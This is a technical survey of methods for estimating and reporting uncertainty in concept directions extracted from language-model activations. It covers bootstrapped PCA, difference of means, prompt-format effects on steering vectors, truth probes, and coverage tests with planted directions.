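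For steering with several directions at once, *Neural FOXP2* (2026) defines a stability score for the whole subspace. The score is one minus the average sine of the principal angles between each resampled subspace and the original. The paper combines this score with a measure of how stable the model's outputs are, so stable outputs could make up for an unstable subspace in the combined number.

### Does the spread show which concepts a model represents badly?

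Piratla, Heo and colleagues tested this on an image classifier in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (2023). They were concerned with two kinds of uncertainty other than sampling variability: the network's layer may not encode the concept, or a particular image may show it only ambiguously.

The U-ACE method uses CLIP to score how well each image matches a concept's name, then finds the direction in the classifier's layer that best reproduces those scores. Let cos α be the cosine similarity between CLIP's scores and the scores from that direction, and let cos θ be CLIP's similarity between one image and the concept's name. U-ACE gives that image a concept score of cos θ cos α, with an error of sin θ sin α. The error is large when the layer can't reproduce CLIP's scores. It can't serve as a sampling error because it has no term for the number of images.

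U-ACE uses these errors to give less weight to poorly represented concepts when it estimates how important each concept is to the classifier. Piratla and colleagues compared its importance scores for a scene classifier with scores based on human annotations. The average difference was 0.09 on one image collection, compared with 0.13 to 0.19 for three other methods, and 0.11 on another, compared with 0.18 to 0.41.

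For error bars, the more relevant experiment is in an appendix. Piratla and colleagues refitted the concept directions 100 times with different random seeds and data splits, and measured how much each concept's scores varied. They compared this spread with the error rate of a classifier trained on human labels, for 215 concepts. If the spread revealed which concepts the layer represents badly, the two should agree. Their cosine similarity was −0.13, compared with 0.36 for U-ACE's errors. (Neither variances nor error rates can be negative, so they presumably centred the values first, which would make these figures correlations.)

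The spread could still be a good measure of sampling variability, because the error rate measures something else. The comparison is also noisy, since some concepts had as few as two positive examples. Even so, it is a reason not to read a narrow error bar as a sign that the network represents the concept well. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses bootstrapping differently, to address uncertainty about what a neuron means. It resamples the data used to label the neuron and reports a set of plausible concepts instead of one.

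### Resampling prompts in circuit discovery

The closest parallel to EPCA's resampling comes from research on circuits, which are small sets of connections in a model that account for a particular behaviour. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompt pairs for each task and reran the whole circuit search on each one. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks, including choosing the verb form that agrees with a noun.

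The paper measures agreement by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Average agreement across bootstrap resamples was 0.561. Agreement ranged from 0.33 for the instruction-tuned Llama on one task to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on verb agreement. The paper tentatively suggests 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only the GPT-2 verb circuit reached it.

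These numbers partly reflect the last step of the method, which keeps only some of the connections. A small change in a connection's estimated importance can move it across the cut-off, much as a small change in a vector can reverse a borderline sensitivity. A single difference also lowers the index a lot when circuits are small. If two circuits have six connections each and differ in one, they share five of the seven distinct connections, for an index of 0.71. A direction has no such cut-off, so we shouldn't expect concept directions to be as unstable as circuits.

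Méloux and colleagues also repeated the search on newly generated data sets, where the average index rose to 0.790, and on paraphrased prompts, where it was 0.799. They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. This is hard to accept as it stands, because newly generated data sets contain sampling noise too. If the bootstrap imitated fresh sampling correctly, circuits from resamples should agree about as well as circuits from fresh data.

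The bootstrap may have overstated the instability, for instance because a resample contains fewer distinct prompts than a fresh data set. Or the original and new data may have differed in some other way. Such a difference seems likely to be at least partly responsible, because on one task, circuits for Llama-3.2-1B failed to match the full model's output on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but only 15% in the experiment with new data. This is the right kind of comparison to make, but it doesn't settle whether the bootstrap works for circuits.

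### Direct evidence on EPCA

A brief literature search found no study that applies EPCA to neural activations or measures how often an interval for a concept direction contains the population direction. The studies above provide only part of this evidence. Braun's results give a rough idea of how much a direction from about 100 contrast pairs varies, but they use the difference of means rather than PCA. The Aurora study shows that bootstrapped PCA can distinguish a very stable direction from an unstable one in real activations, but not whether the bootstrap spread matches the actual sampling variability.

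Wenkmann and Garreau's design is the closest to what a coverage test needs. With a large pool of contrast pairs, a researcher could treat the direction from the whole pool as the population direction, draw many small sets from the pool, run EPCA on each, and count how often the interval contains the pool's direction. The researcher would compute the activations only once, so the repeated PCA would use most of the compute.

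## Does the direction hold when the prompts change?

Even an interval that passes such a coverage test describes only the pool its pairs came from. A pool that expresses the same concept in different words may have a different direction, and resampling the original pool can't show how far apart the two directions are.

### Spread within templates and distance between them

Suppose a researcher writes two honesty templates, A and B, and puts 100 statements into each. The direction from each template has a typical error of 5°, but the two directions are 60° apart. A researcher who has only template A would report an error of about 5° and could not detect the 60° difference from that data.

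If the average differences for templates A and B are equally long, PCA on the sign-mixed differences from all 200 pairs returns a direction halfway between them, 30° from each. Resampling single pairs barely changes the balance between A and B, so the pooled direction still moves by only about 5°. The resulting interval is narrow and excludes both templates' directions. Resampling whole templates would reveal the disagreement, but two templates are too few to measure it.

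With pooled PCA, the bootstrap spread shows disagreement between templates more clearly when the disagreement is large, so moderately different templates can be more misleading than nearly unrelated ones. If the average differences have length one and the cosine between them is c, they contribute (1 + c)/2 to the variance along the halfway direction and (1 − c)/2 along the perpendicular direction in their plane. These contributions are 0.75 and 0.25 at 60°, but 0.53 and 0.47 at 86°. Because they are nearly equal at 86°, a slight surplus of A pairs in a resample pulls the first direction well towards A, and the spread rises to roughly 20°.

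### Seven prompt types for the same behaviours

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured such distances in Llama 2 7B Chat, on the 36 data sets that Braun's thesis also uses. They made seven prompt types by combining one or more of three elements: an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, five worked examples, and a prefilled answer. For each type and data set, they computed the difference of means from 250 pairs.

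The cosines between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, or angles from 86° down to 31°. Within a type, vectors from repeated draws of 200 to 500 samples had cosines above 0.99, or angles below about 8°. These smaller angles understate the sampling variation, because draws of this size from a data set of 1,000 samples overlap. The estimate of q ≈ 31 from Braun's convergence results implies that vectors from two separate sets of 250 pairs would be about 27° apart, which is still less than the smallest angle between prompt types.

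Part of the distance comes from token position. Braun and colleagues read the activation at the answer token when the answer is prefilled, and otherwise at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. But position can't explain all of it, because cosines were as low as 0.25 among the types with a prefilled answer and 0.32 among those without.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers to separate true from false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For simple facts about cities, the direction learned from bare statements was almost at right angles to the direction learned from the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?", but directions learned with differently worded instructions were closely aligned. A researcher who tried only different phrasings of the instruction would see good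 agreement and might wrongly conclude that the direction also applies to text with no instruction.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied relations between words, such as "opposite of", in four models. They built "function vectors" by adding the outputs of the few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to correct answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90, but those for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. They also built "concept vectors" from other heads, whose outputs for a relation stayed similar across formats.

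One example shows how the format affects steering. The prompt mixed examples of opposites with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". The table shows which token gained the most probability from adding each vector for "opposite of".

| Format of the source prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
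| Open-ended, French | "su", probably the start of *sucré*, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The multiple-choice function vector mostly reproduced the layout of its source prompts. Bootstrapping those prompts would not have revealed this, because they all had that layout. Concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but function vectors generally had larger effects when the formats matched.

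Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that directions can hold when the format changes, in *From Stories to Features*. For each of 1,036 concepts, they used language models to write 1,000 pairs of stories, with one story for the concept and one for its opposite. They gave the stories to Qwen3-8B in five formats, such as plain text or a chatbot's reply. The average cosines between directions from different formats ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, which correspond to angles of 14° to 23°.

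These angles are much smaller than those between Braun and colleagues' prompt types, probably because the contrast lies in the stories. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged activations over story tokens only and used the same surrounding text on both sides of each pair. In several of Braun and colleagues' prompt types, the instructions or examples contain the contrast. Even so, changing the format moved the direction more than resampling the stories would be expected to, since vectors from two separate halves of the stories were at most about 6° apart (a cosine of 0.994 or more).

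### Precise averages of scattered pairs

The seven prompt types gave different directions, but steering with them had similar effects. Braun and colleagues measured steering by the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. Directions from every prompt type increased this difference on average, but they decreased it for 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the prompt type. For individual data sets, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

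*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) had found the same problem with 40 data sets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. One cause was a bias towards particular answer labels. Some behaviours were easier to steer when "A" was the matching answer and others when "B" was, even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels before extracting the vectors.

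They also tested the vectors under new system prompts and user instructions, measuring steerability as the slope of the average score difference against the multiple of the vector added. Steerability under the original and changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones, though on average less well.

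Braun and colleagues looked at directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair difference and the mean of those differences, to explain why some data sets steer better than others. Directional agreement depends on how much single pairs vary, unlike a standard error, which depends on how much their average would vary in a new sample.

Both depend on q, the variance of a single difference divided by the squared length of the average difference. In high dimensions, a single difference typically lies at an angle of arctan √q from the population direction, and the average of n independent differences lies at about arctan √(q/n). The table compares a data set whose pairs agree fairly well with one whose pairs are widely scattered.

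| | q = 1 | q = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of a single difference | 45° | 80° |
| Error of the average, 250 pairs | 3.6° | 19° |
| Error of the average, 7,750 pairs | 0.6° | 3.6° |

An average over 7,750 scattered pairs is as precise as one over 250 pairs that agree. But the individual differences are still 80° from the average, and adding more pairs doesn't change that. If the right change to the activation differs from prompt to prompt, adding the same vector for every prompt will work poorly, no matter how precisely the researcher has estimated it.

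Directional agreement can look too high in small samples because each difference is part of the mean it is compared with. Ten unrelated high-dimensional differences of equal length have an average cosine of about 1/√10, or 0.32, with their own mean. With 250 differences, the average cosine falls to 0.06.

For a fixed number of pairs, directional agreement and the standard error should therefore rank data sets in the same order. Consistent with this, Braun found that data sets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way, and that vectors for more steerable data sets converged faster. So a narrow error bar from 250 pairs is some evidence that a vector will steer well, but narrowing the bar by collecting more pairs adds no such evidence.

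Comparing prompt types weakens even this evidence. When the prompts contained instructions but no prefilled answer, 10 pairs gave a very stable vector in most data sets, with cosines above 0.95, but these vectors steered no better than the others. They probably converged quickly because the pairs in a data set share their instructions, so every difference contains the same contrast between two pieces of text. As with a single template, this repetition makes both the standard error and the directional agreement look good.

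Activations can contain the relevant information even when steering works poorly. In the less steerable data sets, positive and negative activations overlapped considerably along the difference of means, but a classifier separated them along another direction with little or no overlap. Braun concludes that a single steering direction approximates these behaviours poorly. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions in one model.

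*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the comparison to six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The 38 data sets covered personality, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor of steerability in the study was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference of means divided by the combined variance of the positive and negative activations. This ratio's correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models, compared with 0.63 to 0.82 for directional agreement.

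Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounted for about 58% of the variance. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either the data set or the layer. The ratio is therefore a useful but incomplete warning sign. It also doesn't account for how the prompts are paired, so the differences between closely matched prompts can agree well even when the ratio is low.

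Bhattarai and Alhanai also ran a simulation in which they built artificial activations from a known direction and many other features, then estimated that direction by the difference of means. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimate matched the true direction. But as they describe the simulation, only the amount of the true feature differs systematically between positive and negative examples, so all the error is sampling error and would vanish with unlimited data. In real prompts, another property may differ along with the concept. The difference of means then includes both, which a high signal-to-noise ratio doesn't rule out.

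### Stable directions for the wrong property

Word length is one such property. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that represent relations between words, such as a country and its capital, by subtracting one word's activations from the other's in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b. But the first principal direction of the differences mainly encoded how much longer one word's last token was than the other's.

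Word length varies in almost any list of words, so this direction would probably be stable under a bootstrap and reappear with a fresh list. Li and colleagues removed such distracting directions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that vary more between groups than within them. The word pairs then formed much tighter clusters by relation, but this method requires labels for the relations, which plain PCA does not use. The example is a hard case for PCA because the layer is so close to the raw tokens and the data mixed several relations.

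A direction can also capture the output label instead of the concept. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. On contradictions, success almost always meant answering "contradiction", and failure meant answering "entailment", so a vector that contrasts successes with failures mostly contrasts the two answers. The paper reports that steering with the first principal component reduced accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%, as we would expect from a vector that promotes a label instead of better reasoning. Balancing the successes and failures within each class is one way to cancel the label.

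PCA can also reveal a concept in templated statements but miss it in more varied ones. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct factual statements under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. For templated statements about cities, the first two principal components clearly separated true from false under all three instructions. For two open-domain collections with more varied sentences, the first two components did not separate true from false in any layer. Trained classifiers could still predict the model's answers on both of these collections.

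Long and colleagues explain that vocabulary and sentence structure dominate the variance in longer, more varied sentences. When every sentence has the form "The city of X is in Y", these vary much less, so truth can rank near the top of the principal components. They ran PCA on the activations themselves, and subtracting matched pairs would remove some of this variation. Still, their result is a good reason to doubt that a principal direction from templated facts will also be a leading direction in ordinary text.

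It is also unclear whether such classifiers detect truth or the answer the model is about to give. Under the honest instruction, the Llama model answered correctly for 97% of simple affirmative statements, so the two are hard to tell apart. Under the deceptive instruction, it answered correctly for only 10%, so a direction that tracks truth and one that tracks the upcoming answer would give opposite scores for most statements. The deceptive prompts are therefore a much better test than more statements under the honest instruction.

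Poulis and colleagues found a similar confusion with negation. They trained classifiers on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, these classifiers separated true from false statements almost perfectly, but when tested on negated statements, they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. They relied on a signal that reverses with negation, which the researchers attribute to the statement's polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated). In the middle layers, the classifiers handled negation well.

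This problem may be smaller in stronger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the direction for affirmative statements and the general truth direction were more consistent in more capable models. Most studies in this section used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the exact angles may not carry over to much larger models.

### Testing what a direction means

Researchers can check for these failures by testing a direction's meaning directly, both on new kinds of prompts and by intervening on the model. Scherbakov and colleagues did both. They first left out one language, one genre or one of the two story-writing models at a time, and used the resulting vectors to classify the omitted stories. The median AUROC was at least 0.993 in every test. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

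A vector can classify stories well even when its direction is imprecise, because many different directions separate the same two groups. With 8 stories on each side, the median AUROC on new stories was 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two independently extracted vectors had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, an angle of more than 60°. With 128 stories, the AUROC was at least 0.985 and the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93.

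These stories were synthetic, so Scherbakov and colleagues next searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text. For each vector, they took the highest-scoring texts and used another language model to check whether the highlighted words expressed the concept. Every concept had at least one confirmed example in each model family, and about 99% had at least 16. This is real evidence that the vectors work outside the stories, but the check covered only the extreme scores in a very large collection, so we learn little about how well a vector would sort ordinary texts.

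The intervention test involved adding the vectors to the activations while the models answered neutral prompts. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. The answer's score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. At the best layer and strength, the average score was between 1.18 and 1.27 in the three model families. The vectors seem to influence the intended concepts, but the scores were well below the maximum of 2.

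Steering alone can't identify a unique direction for a concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that many geometrically different vectors had practically the same effect on behaviour. The vectors from the seven prompt types were also up to 86° apart but steered about equally well. So even if adding an honesty vector makes a model more honest, other vectors may work just as well, and the honesty vector's individual coordinates may mean little.

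Held-out prompts are most informative when they separate the concept from a specific rival explanation. For a truth direction, the researcher could use negated statements to test whether it tracks polarity instead, and deceptive instructions to test whether it tracks the answer the model is about to give. For an honesty direction built from instructions to be honest or dishonest, they could use texts in which honesty varies but no instruction mentions it. Each test rules out only the explanation it was designed to test, and none will detect a property that changes with the concept in every prompt the researcher tries.

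## How should error bars for a concept direction be computed and reported?

The procedure below combines the remedies for signs, matching, dependence and small bags. Most of its parts have published support, but the combination is a proposal. The steps apply it to the grid of 20 honesty templates and 50 statements.

### The procedure

1. State which prompts the direction should describe. Here, that might be every honesty instruction this team of writers would produce, applied to statements from one encyclopedia.
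2. Choose the sampling units, which here are the templates and the statements. Average the five token positions, or keep only one, so that the grid has 1,000 rows.
3. Keep contrast pairs intact by subtracting the dishonest activation from the honest one before any resampling. If a few differences are very long, scale them all to length one.
4. Extract the direction from the full data. Enter every difference twice, once with each sign, so that the mean is exactly zero and centring removes nothing. Run PCA and choose the sign that gives the honest-minus-dishonest differences a positive average score.
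5. Draw 20 templates and 50 statements with replacement and take every combination. Repeat the whole extraction on the result, including scaling, centring, the choice of sign and any choice of layer. Do this at least 1,000 times.
6. Match each resample's leading directions one-to-one with those from the full data if the labels would identify the concept direction whatever its rank. Otherwise, keep the first direction from each resample.
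7. Check the eigenvalue gap by counting the resamples whose first direction is closer to the full data's second direction than to its first. If they exceed a few percent, report the plane of the two directions instead.
8. Report the angle from the full-data direction that contains 95% of the resampled directions. If the bags contain only a fraction of the units, multiply the angle by the square root of that fraction, which should be the same for templates and statements.

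Published results support the two-way resampling in step 5 when the eigenvalue is well separated and there are many templates and statements. They also support the confidence cone in step 8 when the rows are independent and have few coordinates. Simulations favour one-to-one matching, though they used canonical correlation analysis rather than PCA. The use of both signs follows from simple algebra. The sign rule and the gap count are proposals.

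Choosing the sign from each resample's own labels is stricter than the sign alignment of Fisher and colleagues, which never gives an angle above 90°. If the resample's labels give the opposite sign, the angle exceeds 90°, as it should, because a new study could also get the sign wrong.

The gap count replaces thresholds that assume independent rows. Zhang and Tong showed that dependence between rows can increase the tilt for a given gap, so a threshold for 1,000 independent rows is too lenient for 1,000 rows built from 20 templates.

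Repeating the whole extraction in each resample matters because every choice that depends on the data adds variation. For example, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* picks the layer where a direction best separates 16 contrast pairs, then computes the separation score from the same pairs. A bootstrap that kept that layer fixed would miss the variation from choosing it. *Nudgeability* (2026), a study of how reasoning models respond to signals of confidence, sets a good example by resampling whole problems and recomputing the full estimate, including its random denominator, in each of 20,000 resamples.

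### A simpler error bar for the difference of means

For labelled pairs, the error bar for the difference of means can be computed without a bootstrap, matching or an eigenvalue gap. If the units are separate prompts, the researcher averages the differences within each prompt, computes the variance of these averages in each coordinate, adds up the variances, and divides the sum by the number of prompts. Wenkmann and Garreau use the same formula for independent reference examples.

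The grid needs one more term. Let A be the variance of the 20 template means, summed over coordinates, and S the same for the 50 statement means. Let E be the variance that remains after removing template and statement effects. The total variance of the overall mean difference is then approximately

V = A/20 + S/50 − E/1,000

The last term is subtracted because A/20 and S/50 both include pair-specific variation, so their sum counts it twice. In the earlier example, templates, statements and pairs had variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. This gives A = 0.1 + 0.8/50 = 0.116 and S = 0.1 + 0.8/20 = 0.14, so V is 0.0058 + 0.0028 − 0.0008 = 0.0078. This is the true value, whereas two-way resampling gave 0.0090 on average.

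In high dimensions, dividing the square root of V by the length of the mean difference gives roughly the sine of the typical angular error. Suppose a single difference has a total variance 31 times the squared length of the true average, as Braun's convergence results implied, and this variance is split between templates, statements and pairs in the same proportions. The typical error is then 26°, whereas treating the 1,000 pairs as independent would give 10°.

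The formula also has an advantage in high dimensions, because V has the right average value for any number of coordinates and includes error outside the span of the rows, which resampled directions can't show.

For labelled pairs and a single direction, the difference of means is therefore usually the better choice. PCA is more useful in three situations:

- The researcher doesn't know which member of each pair expresses the concept more strongly.
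- The concept may need several directions.
- Every pair shares an unwanted difference in format, and centring can remove it.

Wenkmann and Garreau caution that their own recommendation of the difference of means concerns stability, not which method works best in later use.

### Testing coverage with a planted direction

A researcher can test whether any method's error bars have the right width on real activations by planting a direction in those activations. The test needs a much larger pool of templates and statements than one study uses, for example 200 templates crossed with 500 statements.

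1. Subtract the pool's average difference from every row. Choose a random unit vector v and remove each row's component along it. The rows keep their real variation between templates, statements and pairs.
2. Add a multiple of v to each row. Take the multiples from the rows' original scores along the honesty direction, so that the strength of the signal varies realistically. First shuffle the template labels and the statement labels of these scores, so that strength is unrelated to the rest of the row.
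3. Check that v is the first principal direction of the pool, apart from a small error.
4. Draw 20 templates and 50 statements with replacement, run the whole procedure, and record whether the nominal 95% region contains v.
5. Repeat with 1,000 fresh draws. If the true coverage is 95%, the observed share should be within about 1.4 percentage points of it.

The researcher should also record the average width of the regions, because a region that covers nearly every direction will almost always contain v. Running the ordinary bootstrap on the same draws would show how much two-way resampling helps. The test takes a million runs of PCA.

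Fisher and colleagues provide the closest precedent. They treated the first five principal directions of their sleep recordings as the true directions, drew scores from the distributions of the real scores, and added Gaussian noise. They varied the number of people from 100 to 392 and the number of measurements from 900 to 20,000. Across 54 settings, the median coverage of nominal 95% intervals for single coordinates ranged from 93.2% to 98.1%. Coverage of the confidence cones improved with more people and better-separated eigenvalues.

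The number of measurements made no consistent difference, partly because Fisher and colleagues kept the total noise variance constant as they added measurements, so the effective rank hardly changed. Their simulated people were also independent. Activations from a grid of prompts would be a harder test in both respects.

A planted signal can't show whether the model represents honesty along one direction, because the researcher has put the same vector into every row. It can't reveal a confound such as answer length either, because the planted strength is unrelated to everything else in the prompt. The model doesn't compute the planted signal, so the test is no evidence about steering. If one person wrote all 200 templates, good coverage applies only to that person's templates. A useful variant tilts v in a different random direction for each template, to check that the region widens when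 the direction varies between templates.

### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling labels shows what the same analysis would find if the labels meant nothing. For the grid, the researcher should swap the "honest" and "dishonest" labels on all 50 of a template's pairs together, because those pairs share the same two instructions.

With PCA, the control must use a result that depends on the labels. Swapping labels only reverses the sign of a difference, and the procedure includes every difference with both signs, so PCA finds the same line. One suitable result is a held-out score. The researcher extracts a direction from ten templates and 25 statements, chooses its sign, and averages the scores of the pairs formed from the other templates and statements.

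*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the p-value as

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of shuffles. The test is valid for any B, but p can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles.

The number of templates also limits how small the p-value can be. Five templates allow only 32 ways to assign the labels. Reversing every label also reverses the direction and leaves the held-out score unchanged, so when the test includes every assignment, p can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. Adding statements doesn't lower this minimum. Similarly, *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) notes that a sign test on models trained from three random seeds can't reach the 5% level even if all three agree, and that more prompts don't count as more training runs.

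This control is easy for honesty instructions to pass, because the words "honest" and "dishonest" already differ. *Dead Salmons* suggests the harder control of running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. In one of its experiments, linear classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing from every layer of a trained BERT model, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomly reinitialised copies.

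The same paper found that some principal components of a BERT model with random weights correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05 without correction for the number of components and layers. The control therefore has to include any search, so a researcher who picks the best of several layers should pick the best layer again in every shuffle.

### Comparing disjoint sets of templates

The researcher should also extract directions from two sets of templates that have no statements in common, and measure the angle between them. If the split is random, this angle tests the error bar. In the difference-of-means example, halves with ten templates and 25 statements each should give directions about 49° apart, although the direction from the full grid has an error of only 26°. A much larger angle would suggest that the error bar is too narrow.

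Splitting by author, format or language is a different test, because it compares populations. Scherbakov and colleagues provide enough data to separate population differences from sampling error. For each concept, they compared the direction from one group of stories with the direction from all the other stories. The table also gives the angle expected from sampling alone, calculated from how closely the directions from random quarters of the stories agreed.

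| Split of the 1,000 story pairs | Expected from sampling alone | Observed median in three models |
|---|---|---|
| Two random halves | 6° | 6° |
| One language against the other four | 8° | 16–19° |
| One genre against the other nine | 10° | 23–24° |
| One story-writing model against the other | 6° | 29–30° |

The last row stands out most because each side has as many stories as each random half. A study using only one of the story-writing models would have reported a precise direction and missed a 30° difference.

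A narrow error bar doesn't predict which concept directions will stay stable under such changes, either. Across the 1,036 concepts, how quickly a direction converged was almost unrelated to how much it moved when Scherbakov and colleagues changed the prompt format (rank correlations of at most 0.13 in absolute value).

Random vectors are a poor baseline for judging whether two directions agree, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions as 0.016 to 0.020, so even a cosine of 0.05 looks significant against that baseline. But if the variance along the jth direction falls as 1/j over 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated activations has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

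A better baseline for the difference of means is the cosine between directions computed from shuffled labels. For PCA, the researcher can use neutral pairs, such as two honest versions of each instruction. If directions computed from neutral pairs with disjoint templates agree as closely as the honesty directions do, the agreement probably reflects common background variation rather than honesty.

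### Carrying the uncertainty through to scores and steering

When researchers care about the output of a model that uses PCA, Fisher and colleagues advise them to compute the interval for that output. For a monitor, this means scoring each text with every resampled direction and reporting the spread of the scores. If the monitor has a threshold, the researcher can also report the share of resampled directions that score the text above it.

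For the difference of means, the variance of a score can again be calculated with a formula. A score is a dot product with the text's activation, so the researcher can replace each template and statement mean with its dot product with that activation and apply the formula for V. Wenkmann and Garreau prove the corresponding result for sensitivities. This formula gives the variance of the unscaled score, and dividing by the squared length of the mean difference gives the approximate variance for a unit vector.

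A direction that is off by 26° keeps about 90% of a text's true score and adds 44% of the text's score along some unknown perpendicular direction. As with TCAV scores, averaging over more texts doesn't remove this error. For the error bars to also include uncertainty from the choice of texts, the researcher has to resample the texts separately.

A direction must also be scored on texts that weren't used to compute it, because it fits those too well. Each two-way resample leaves out about 7 templates and 18 statements on average, so about 130 pairs share no template or statement with the resample. Scoring on these pairs is fairer and requires no new data.

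Steering takes more computation because the model has to generate new answers for each direction. About 50 resampled directions, scaled to equal length, are enough to estimate the standard deviation of the effect to within roughly 10%. The researcher should use the same test prompts each time and repeat one direction several times to measure how much of the spread comes from random generation. For very small steering strengths, the effect is approximately the dot product of the vector with a gradient, so the score formula applies. This approximation is unlikely to hold at strengths that visibly change the model's answers.

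### What to report

*Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers report uncertainty, a control and the scope of the claim. If several explanations fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them. For two nearly tied directions, this means reporting the plane they span. The table applies these recommendations to the honesty grid.

| Item | Details for the grid | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Population and sampling units | Source of the 20 templates and 50 statements | Standard sampling theory |
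| Extraction | Model, layer, token position, scaling, signs, and how the researcher chose them | Published practice |
| 95% angle, or plane | Two-way resampling, with the number of resamples | Large-sample theory, not yet checked on activations |
| Eigenvalues | First two, effective rank, and share of resamples closer to the second direction | Published theory, but the cut-off is a proposal |
| Planted-direction test | Coverage and average width | Proposal, with a precedent in sleep recordings |
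| Shuffled labels | p-value, number of shuffles, and unit of shuffling | Published test, but swapping whole templates is a proposal |
| Disjoint templates | Angles for random splits and for splits by author or format | Published comparisons, but the neutral-pair baseline is a proposal |
| Score or steering effect | Interval on new texts | Published for linear scores, a proposal for steering |
| Omitted variation | Other models, layers, formats and writers | Published practice, as in *Nudgeability* |
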